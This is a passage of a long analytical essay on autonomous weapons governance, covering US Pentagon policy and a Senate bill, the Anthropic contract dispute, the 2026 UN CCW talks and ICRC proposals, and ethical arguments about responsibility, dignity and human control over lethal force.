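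Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the directive's last update, told NOTUS that the current text was written to adapt to new technology and that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, however, fears that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. Horowitz is surely right that no commander wants a drone that attacks friendly troops, but a weapon can reliably avoid those troops and still wrongly attack a van whose loss wouldn't matter to the side using it.

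Pentagon policy may be moving beyond AI that initiates actions under human monitoring. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April, adding a chapter on the future. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the chapter says that the speed of war and enemies' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide any.

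The doctrine's chapter about the future does not authorise any weapon, and the doctrine still makes commanders responsible for following the law of war. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Still, planners read doctrine to learn what they will be expected to do. The document is unclassified but not public, so few outsiders can check what it says.

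### The Senate's bill

The annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on June 10 would define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more closely. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end an attack. The weapon would have to include a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers adequate data, and record how it selected targets. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo, and would set up a register of failures and near misses.

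An inspector can check for these things. If the bill means that people must be able to intervene during every attack, it would forbid a drone with no radio link, which the current directive does not forbid. It would do little for Patriot crews, who already have an abort command but in 2003 lacked time and good information. NOTUS points out that the bill also does not specify what human judgment consists of.

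Much would depend on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which the bill makes responsible for making sure that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Otherwise, the bill supports the technology and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, instructing it to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive. Congress had not yet agreed on a final bill when National Law Review published *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* in October.

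### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

For a few weeks in early 2026, the most specific limit on American autonomous weapons was in a software contract. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military uses on classified networks, refused to drop its contract's safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

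The US government holds that the chain of command should decide how to fight, within the law, and that troops can't depend on a tool its maker might switch off. NSPM-11 later made this position general policy. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces rely on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

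The Cove reports that the government terminated Anthropic's federal contract on February 27, that a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction in the company's favour on March 26, and that the federal appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay on April 8. Both rulings were interim, and neither decided whether the military may use AI in fully autonomous weapons.

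The government has a point that a supplier is poorly suited to setting the rules of war, since nobody elected Anthropic and the Pentagon can buy from a less scrupulous competitor. But "any lawful use" is only as restrictive as the law, and American law on autonomous weapons consists essentially of the general duties of humanitarian law and a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

### What the UN experts agreed

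The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The convention's latest protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on "elements of an instrument". It officially adopted its report on September 4, 2026, although it was already early on September 5 because the chair had stopped the clock. The agreed elements, which are not binding, include a description of autonomous weapons, a confirmation that humanitarian law applies to them, a requirement of control and human judgment, and measures on risk and accountability.

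The description depends on what a weapon can do, not what its makers designed it for. It would therefore apparently cover a drone such as the Altius, which may be able to attack alone even though its operator approves each target. In a transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explains that attacking a particular formation picked out by people does not make a weapon autonomous, but that a weapon that selects its own targets from a class is covered. The Pentagon draws a similar line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

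The draft text on human control got weaker as the deadline approached. Bonnie Docherty's September 1 statement for Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), lists what the draft contained at that point. It would require a responsible chain of command to oversee the weapon and set limits on scale, types of target, time, space and number of engagements. Only a human could change the weapon's targets or mission, and somebody would have to be able to deactivate it.

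The final report left some of this out. Panama complained that it no longer included guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice, and France noted that it set no limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. According to RBC-Ukraine, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours editing the text, and the provisions removed included a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike.

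The wording also changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Docherty had asked for "human" to be attached to both terms. Greece preferred the old order but told the United Nations meeting that it could accept the new one, because the text explains that humans exercise the control.

Losing the words "predictability" and "reliability" probably matters more. A supervisor can't foresee the effects of an unpredictable weapon. Reviewers can test a weapon's reliability, but would struggle to test whether control was appropriate to the context. According to the chair, the report still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Depending on how strict it wants to be, a government could demand good test data to meet this requirement or accept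 a briefing.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report went to the convention's Review Conference, held in Geneva from November 16 to 20, which had to decide what to do with it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed wording changed during the week. Early on, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon that had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the text on the screen was a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by 3:30.

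States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Anews reports that the experts have two years to do this and will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold, who writes for an organisation that favours a treaty, says the United States and Russia both weakened the text and got what they wanted. RBC-Ukraine reports that diplomats who spoke to The Guardian accused the Russian delegation of stalling in bad faith but said the Americans wanted a statement everyone could accept. Both accounts can be true, since a government can want an agreement but prefer a weak one.

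The main positions were as follows:

- The United States opposes a binding treaty for now. In September it asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions, to work out how existing law applies.
- Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.
- Israel is among the roughly one dozen opponents of a binding instrument that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.
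- Turkey joined the September consensus on conditions. It does not accept that the text creates a new legal standard, requires constant direct human control or is a step towards a treaty.
- More than 100 states want new law. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others asked for a treaty within a year.

In November, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine, while China, Iran and Ukraine were willing to support a protocol. France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, so some of these positions may be less firm than they appear.

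Estimates of support depend on what is counted. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted negotiations to start, 70 of them members of the convention. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 in favour of a binding instrument, and the ICRC cites 163 that supported an October resolution in a General Assembly committee. None of these majorities is enough in a body that works by consensus.

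The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Docherty says treaties can take as little as 15 months. South Korea and India warn that separate processes would split the rules and leave out major military powers. The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither earlier treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. A treaty without them could still affect what their allies buy and what manufacturers can sell, but it wouldn't bind the armies now furthest ahead in autonomous weapons.

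### What the Red Cross would forbid

The ICRC wants rules that depend less on words like "appropriate". Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to the experts' text. One would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars.

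The ban on targeting people is based on the difficulty of recognising someone who is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon that targets people wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could end up using them. To illustrate the second rule, it describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

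The table shows how the different rules would treat some particular uses, if states made the UN text binding as it stands.

| Use | Directive 3000.09 | Experts' text, September 2026 | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ship's gun fires automatically at missiles | Allowed without senior review | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drone hunts military radars for nine hours | Allowed after senior review | Allowed if users can comply with humanitarian law | The same |
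| Drone hunts soldiers by itself | Allowed after senior review | No specific ban | Forbidden |
| Drone hunts civilian-type trucks that an army uses | Allowed after senior review | No specific ban | Forbidden |
| Operator approves each target in one second, and the weapon can't attack alone | Allowed without senior review | Not covered | Not covered |

Of the rules discussed here, only the ICRC's additions would stop a use that some armies want. Drones in Ukraine are often used to attack infantry and ordinary vehicles. An army that obeyed these rules would have to keep an operator choosing those targets, even when heavy jamming makes this difficult. The rules are meant to require that human choice, which is also why armies at war may refuse them.

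All three have a gap in the last row. The UN text and the ICRC's additions apply to weapons that can select and attack targets themselves. They don't cover a system like Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve, no matter how little the approver does.

### Is flexible wording a loophole?

There are good reasons for a flexible standard. If a person had to approve every shot, a ship could not defend itself against a salvo of missiles, but a rule loose enough to allow that defense would be too dangerous over a town. A numerical requirement, such as a minimum review time, would not easily replace a flexible standard, because operators can wait it out without checking anything. Humanitarian law also depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", and few people want to replace them with a formula.

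Critics object that when rules require "appropriate" human control, the army using the weapon decides what is appropriate. A defence ministry can assign one tired operator to supervise a hundred drones and call that appropriate to the context, and nothing in the rules' wording would prove it wrong. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, and Turkey has stated on the record that it reads the UN text as adding no legal standard to existing humanitarian law.

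The critics currently have the stronger case, but the problem is a lack of independent, published rulings rather than the standard's flexibility. Civil courts routinely apply a vague standard, reasonable care, to car crashes and surgery. It works because independent judges hear the evidence and publish their reasons, and after enough cases people know roughly what it requires. No comparable body of decisions exists for "appropriate levels of human judgment", because courts rarely hear targeting cases, the evidence is usually secret, and the Pentagon doesn't publish its reviews.

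A flexible standard could become harder to satisfy with a formality if the army had to write down, before fielding a weapon, how much control it considers appropriate in each setting and which test results support that judgment. The entries for a ship's gun and a drone over a town could differ greatly. Someone outside the chain of command would compare the entries with the records and the failures. The Senate's bill includes parts of this approach in its target records and incident register. The UN draft also included parts of it, in its limits on time, area and number of engagements and its requirements for predictability and traceability, before delegates cut it back in September.

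## Who should decide to kill, and who answers for mistakes

Governments in the UN talks disagree about how much control people must keep over a weapon, but they agree that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, somebody has to answer for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), argued that if the weapon is autonomous enough, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible.

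### The responsibility gap

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The sensors worked. The machine recognised the surrender and attacked anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly face one here goes as follows:

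1. An army fights justly only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army of the weapon's limits, or if it has learned from experience and makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander isn't responsible, because the weapon chose the target.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because that would require us to be able to punish it, and it can't suffer.
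5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow writes that an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because courts can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to try. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, and objects only to weapons that would make such cases typical.

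Sparrow's argument concerns machines with aims of their own. He thought the weapons of 2007 were still like artillery, which sometimes misses and for which the commander is responsible. A Harpy or a V2U is probably like artillery too, because people wrote the target profile it attacks. But even if a weapon has no aims of its own, blaming the commander for what it hits seems less fair the harder the weapon is to predict.

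Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, attack the third premise through Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers. Sparrow says that children are independent enough that their commanders don't control them, but not mature enough to answer for what they do. Simpson and Müller reply that nobody doubts that Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped to arm its child soldiers are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a deadly task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligence, and the negligent person answers for the result. This seems right for a commander who sends a badly tested drone into a town, but it doesn't help much with one who took every reasonable care.

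For that case, Simpson and Müller weaken the first premise. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame, because making it stronger would have used resources that were better spent elsewhere. Weapons could have a similar "tolerance level". Engineers would be to blame for failing to build to it, commanders for using the weapon outside its limits, and governments for failing to set proper standards. There would still be some wrongful deaths for which nobody was to blame.

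They require that the weapon expose the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. There are no records for a drone over a town comparable to the flood records that bridge builders use. There is also no good figure for the human force because, as Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

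Others deny that a machine could fall between a tool and a person. Oimann (2023) reports in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* that the philosopher Michael Robillard considers an autonomous weapon either a kind of human institution, for which people answer, or a genuine agent. Oimann thinks much of the dispute depends on whether a writer compares the weapon to a tool or to a soldier.

### Charging the commander

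Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to machines. Rethinking SLIC, a legal research project, notes that the doctrine requires an underlying crime, and a robot that can't form an intention may not have committed one. A fast weapon may also give its commander no warning before the harm occurs, according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026).

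Prosecutors could instead charge the commander over the decision to launch, but they would have to prove what the commander knew and intended. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that in the *Katanga* case the court declined to extend this to recklessness, which means seeing a risk and taking it anyway. By contrast, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in 2003 as enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

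Suppose two commanders send the same drone over the same town, where only 27 percent of what it flags as targets are real targets. The first has read a test report that gives this figure, while the second has seen only a report from a desert range, where nearly everything the drone flagged was a target. A court that accepts recklessness could convict the first commander. The International Criminal Court might find it harder to convict, unless prosecutors showed that the commander was sure civilians would die. The second commander probably committed no crime, even though the same people died. The law gives commanders some reason not to ask for the test report, unless courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

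According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo has also argued that even these lower standards would not be met in most cases where people and machines choose targets together. As of May 2025, Bo knew of no war crimes prosecution over an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting.

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who advises the court's prosecutor, replies that the gap isn't new. A soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and fires at it commits no crime either. As Bo describes Heller's view, the gap matters only if these weapons make it larger. Bo answers that the old gap is no excuse, because people often use the word "mistake" for failures in the system that nobody wanted to fix.

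Bo expects prosecutors to pay more attention to omissions, since a supervisor's main duty is to step in. Closing the responsibility gap this way would mean putting the supervisor on trial. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians while somebody could still stop it. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), that person's criminal liability depends partly on whether the legal system treats a failure to act like an act.

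### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person protects the reputation of the machine.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, and the indicator operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also put off dealing with a filter that had been clogging for weeks.

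In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle to the airflow became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning, which then came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and anything that goes wrong after that counts as the pilot's failure.

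When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had misclassified the victim, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors never charged the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed instead of the operators. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians couldn't have known, and investigators had months to work before the story became public. Supervisors who have a little time and a little information may therefore be more exposed to blame than those who have none, because people can say afterwards that they should have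 acted.

A fairer test is how many careful people in the same position would have stopped the attack. If a veto takes 23 seconds on average and the weapon allows 12, nearly everyone would fail, so a court can learn almost nothing about a supervisor from their failure. The table applies this test to people who had a working stop or refuse button.

| Time | Knowledge | Example | Who should mainly answer |
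|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | Enough | A reviewer with ten minutes and a current map showing a school approves the strike | The reviewer |
| Enough | Too little | The only database available lists the school as military | Those who ran the database and decided on the checks |
| Too little | Enough | A supervisor recognises an airliner with three seconds left | Those who chose automatic fire |
| Too little | Too little | One person gets 20 alerts in a minute, with only labels to go on | Those who designed and staffed the system |

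The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 may have got this wrong. By contrast, Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorising fire on the wrong location, which wounded two Rangers. Ramos had radio intercepts, snipers' reports and the power to wait, so the decision really was Ramos's, even though the reports were wrong. Ramos told the commander at once, "it was my decision and my responsibility".

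Elish studies how the public assigns blame, not how often courts get it wrong, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. The operators were also partly at fault, since the Air France pilots had been trained to recover from a stall. But if the operator takes all the blame, the people who could add time, staff or better screens have less reason to do so, and the supervisor protects them from blame at little expense. Sparrow predicted the same unfairness if an army insisted on holding an officer responsible for a weapon that the officer didn't control.

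*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, suggests that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check" before launch, accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. A general whose career was at risk if a drone failed would probably read the test reports. But accepting responsibility in advance doesn't make the general guilty of anything, and a court shouldn't imprison someone for bad luck. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes "war torts", under which the state would be liable for the harm without anyone having to prove a guilty mind. That would help victims more reliably, though a ministry could pay compensation and keep secret who had accepted the risk.

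### Death by algorithm

Some people would object to a weapon that hunts soldiers even if it never made a mistake and a general willingly answered for every death. They think killing a person is so serious that somebody must consider that person and decide. A weapon that compares an outline and a patch of heat with a stored profile only sorts people, and nobody who could show mercy is involved. Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, calls this "death by algorithm" (2017).

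Sparrow later argued similarly that autonomous weapons express disrespect for enemy soldiers in a way that accepted weapons don't. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that this contrast is illusory. Artillery crews rarely see the people they kill, and a bomb on a barracks kills sleeping soldiers whom nobody considered individually. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner at least chose to strike that place at that moment. They can also accept the comparison and condemn some older weapons too. Sparrow, for example, condemns anti-personnel mines because nobody decides whom they kill.

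Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, considers a man in enemy uniform who approaches a base with a rocket launcher. An operator could select him as a target on that evidence, or a defence system could select anyone who fits the same description. Davidovic sees no moral difference between the two if the information is equally good. This is persuasive as long as the description covers everything that matters. But if the man drops the launcher and sits down, a person can respond to that even if nobody thought to include it in the description.

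The dignity argument also applies to some killings that a human approves. If the officers' account of Lavender is true, someone approved every death without considering who the person was. Anyone who objects to death by algorithm should object to that too, so requiring human approval doesn't by itself meet the objection.

The argument applies most strongly to weapons that target people and barely applies to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. The ICRC makes a similar distinction.

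### Frightened soldiers

The best-known argument on the other side is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's 2009 claim that machines could behave better in war than people do, largely because they don't need to protect themselves. If a car doesn't slow down at a night checkpoint, a soldier has a few seconds to choose between shooting what may be a family and risking death. A robot can wait until the car reaches it, because at worst the robot is destroyed. It also wouldn't act out of revenge, as a soldier might after a friend is killed.

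The human record supports this argument. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating them. The *Vincennes* crew had minutes to decide and correct data, but still shot down an airliner. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, says that critics compare the machine with a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and feels no rage, and that no such soldier exists. Heller thinks sensors and AI are improving so fast that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law of war better than people ever have.

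Ramos, who has made the kind of error Heller describes, disagrees about ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that telling these apart takes judgment about intentions, which more data won't supply. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and that software that flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake in Afghanistan. Nobody has shown that a weapon can make these judgments in a town, but given the pace of progress, the evidence doesn't justify saying that AI never will.

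Removing fear also doesn't guarantee restraint. Drone pilots in Ukraine are far from the people they attack, yet one still killed a soldier who may have been surrendering. A machine will wait before firing only if its owners want it to. Soldiers also sometimes refuse to go along with what their own side is doing. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and Vietnamese villagers and got some of the villagers out. Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would prevent some crimes committed out of fear or anger, but it would also make it easier to carry out crimes ordered as policy.

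### A country under attack

Without autonomous weapons, Ukraine would often lose a soldier or an apartment block. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that interceptor drones now make nearly 30 percent of Ukraine's aerial kills, succeed up to 95 percent of the time with AI assistance, and save costly missiles. A rule that slowed these drones down would lead to more civilian deaths. Russia jams the pilots' radio links and has more soldiers to lose. Ukrainians can reasonably ask why they should suffer losses under a standard that the invader ignores.

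Ukrainians also have an unusually good answer to the charge that robots shift risk from soldiers to foreign civilians. Most of the ground war is on Ukrainian land, so many of the civilians at risk from a faulty Ukrainian drone are Ukrainian. The army therefore has a strong reason to avoid mistaking civilians for targets, though that reason is weaker when its drones operate over Russian territory.

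Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. He is probably right, but that doesn't justify whatever the country does. The law of war binds the defender as well as the invader, partly because nearly every government at war says its survival is at stake. Survival is also a much better argument for some weapons than for others. An interceptor aimed at an attack drone rarely meets a civilian aircraft, since Ukraine's airspace is closed to them. But the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the quadcopters reportedly used near Bakhmut, "Everything it sees will be killed." Even a country fighting for its survival needs to know whether civilians might be in view of such a weapon.

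### If the weapon did better alone

Suppose a weapon makes 50 wrongful strikes in every 1,000 when a person approves its targets and 30 when no one does. Davidovic argues that it would then be very hard to justify keeping the person for safety reasons, and that seems right. Anyone who still insisted on human approval would have to justify the 20 additional wrongful strikes to the victims' families.

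A human reviewer who can only refuse targets can do harm only by blocking correct strikes, by causing delay, which matters a great deal when a missile is coming, or by serving as an excuse for looser software settings. People who pick the targets themselves, or who can override a machine that is correctly holding fire, can also cause wrong strikes directly. Anyone who claims that a weapon does better without a human should therefore say what the human was doing wrong.

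A lower error rate can still mean more mistakes if the army carries out more strikes. If removing the approver cuts the error rate from 5 percent to 3 percent but lets the army make 2,000 strikes instead of 1,000, the army kills the wrong people 60 times instead of 50.

It also matters who bears the remaining risk. Suppose the 50 wrongful strikes include 5 on farmers driving tractors, and the 30 include 20, because the software confuses tractors with tanks. The total falls, but the farmers are four times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller accept that a weapon may leave people with unequal risks if it makes everyone at least as safe as before. By that standard, this weapon isn't ready, because it makes the farmers less safe.

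### Doubts about human control as a standard

Davidovic's deeper worry is that testing can turn a human check into a formality. Suppose testers find that operators distrust a correct identification whenever something nearby looks like a school bus but isn't one. The designers then remove the misleading detail from the screen, and operators agree with the software more often. Each such change may improve accuracy, but after enough of them the screen leads operators to approve, and it is hard to say what their approval adds. Davidovic fears that this "pretend human control" draws attention away from other remedies, such as not using AI at all for some purposes.

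Human approval can be a real check on strikes against fixed targets. Hoskins therefore goes too far in calling the human-in-the-loop idea "a nonsensical argument" on the grounds that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine.

Wood (2026) objects that some definitions of meaningful human control are in effect bans on autonomous weapons, because they require a person to be present throughout. Wood compares a weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets it in the morning controls the temperature all day, even if they forget that a sick colleague is coming and needs a warmer room. Forgetting is a moral failure, but the thermostat still does what they set it to do. Wood argues that a weapon with tight limits can likewise carry out its user's intentions after launch, and that the user stays responsible. Wood contrasts such weapons with systems to which people hand over the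 choice itself.

This fits a drone sent to hit one parked bomber much better than one sent to look for fighters in a town, because in the second case the user has left most of the choice of target to the software. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith. That assumption matters in the case of the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because the people who sent the drone may have had all the control they wanted.

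### What evidence could settle

People who want supervision for its results and people who value it in itself often use the same slogans, but different facts should change their minds. Someone who cares about results should want outsiders to test the same weapon with and without a human approver, in the kind of place where the army plans to use it, and count wrongful strikes, missed targets and delays. If the weapon did better alone in several such places, that person should give up the approver. If approvers caught 90 percent of the wrong targets with few added delays or missed targets, critics such as Davidovic should want to keep them, as Davidovic says.

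No error rate would persuade someone who believes that a person must decide each death, but evidence about how operators make those decisions could change their view of a system. If operators approve attacks in two seconds and can't say an hour later what they approved or why, the system doesn't provide the human decision this person values, however many people it employs. Their view would then require slowing the system down or no longer using it against people.

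To judge whether someone is answerable, as Sparrow demands, we also need evidence of what happens after a wrongful strike. A government could meet much of Sparrow's demand without an operator on the loop if it regularly named the officials who had accepted the error rate and punished those who had been careless. Adding more operators won't help if investigations keep stopping at the operator or ending without a published finding.
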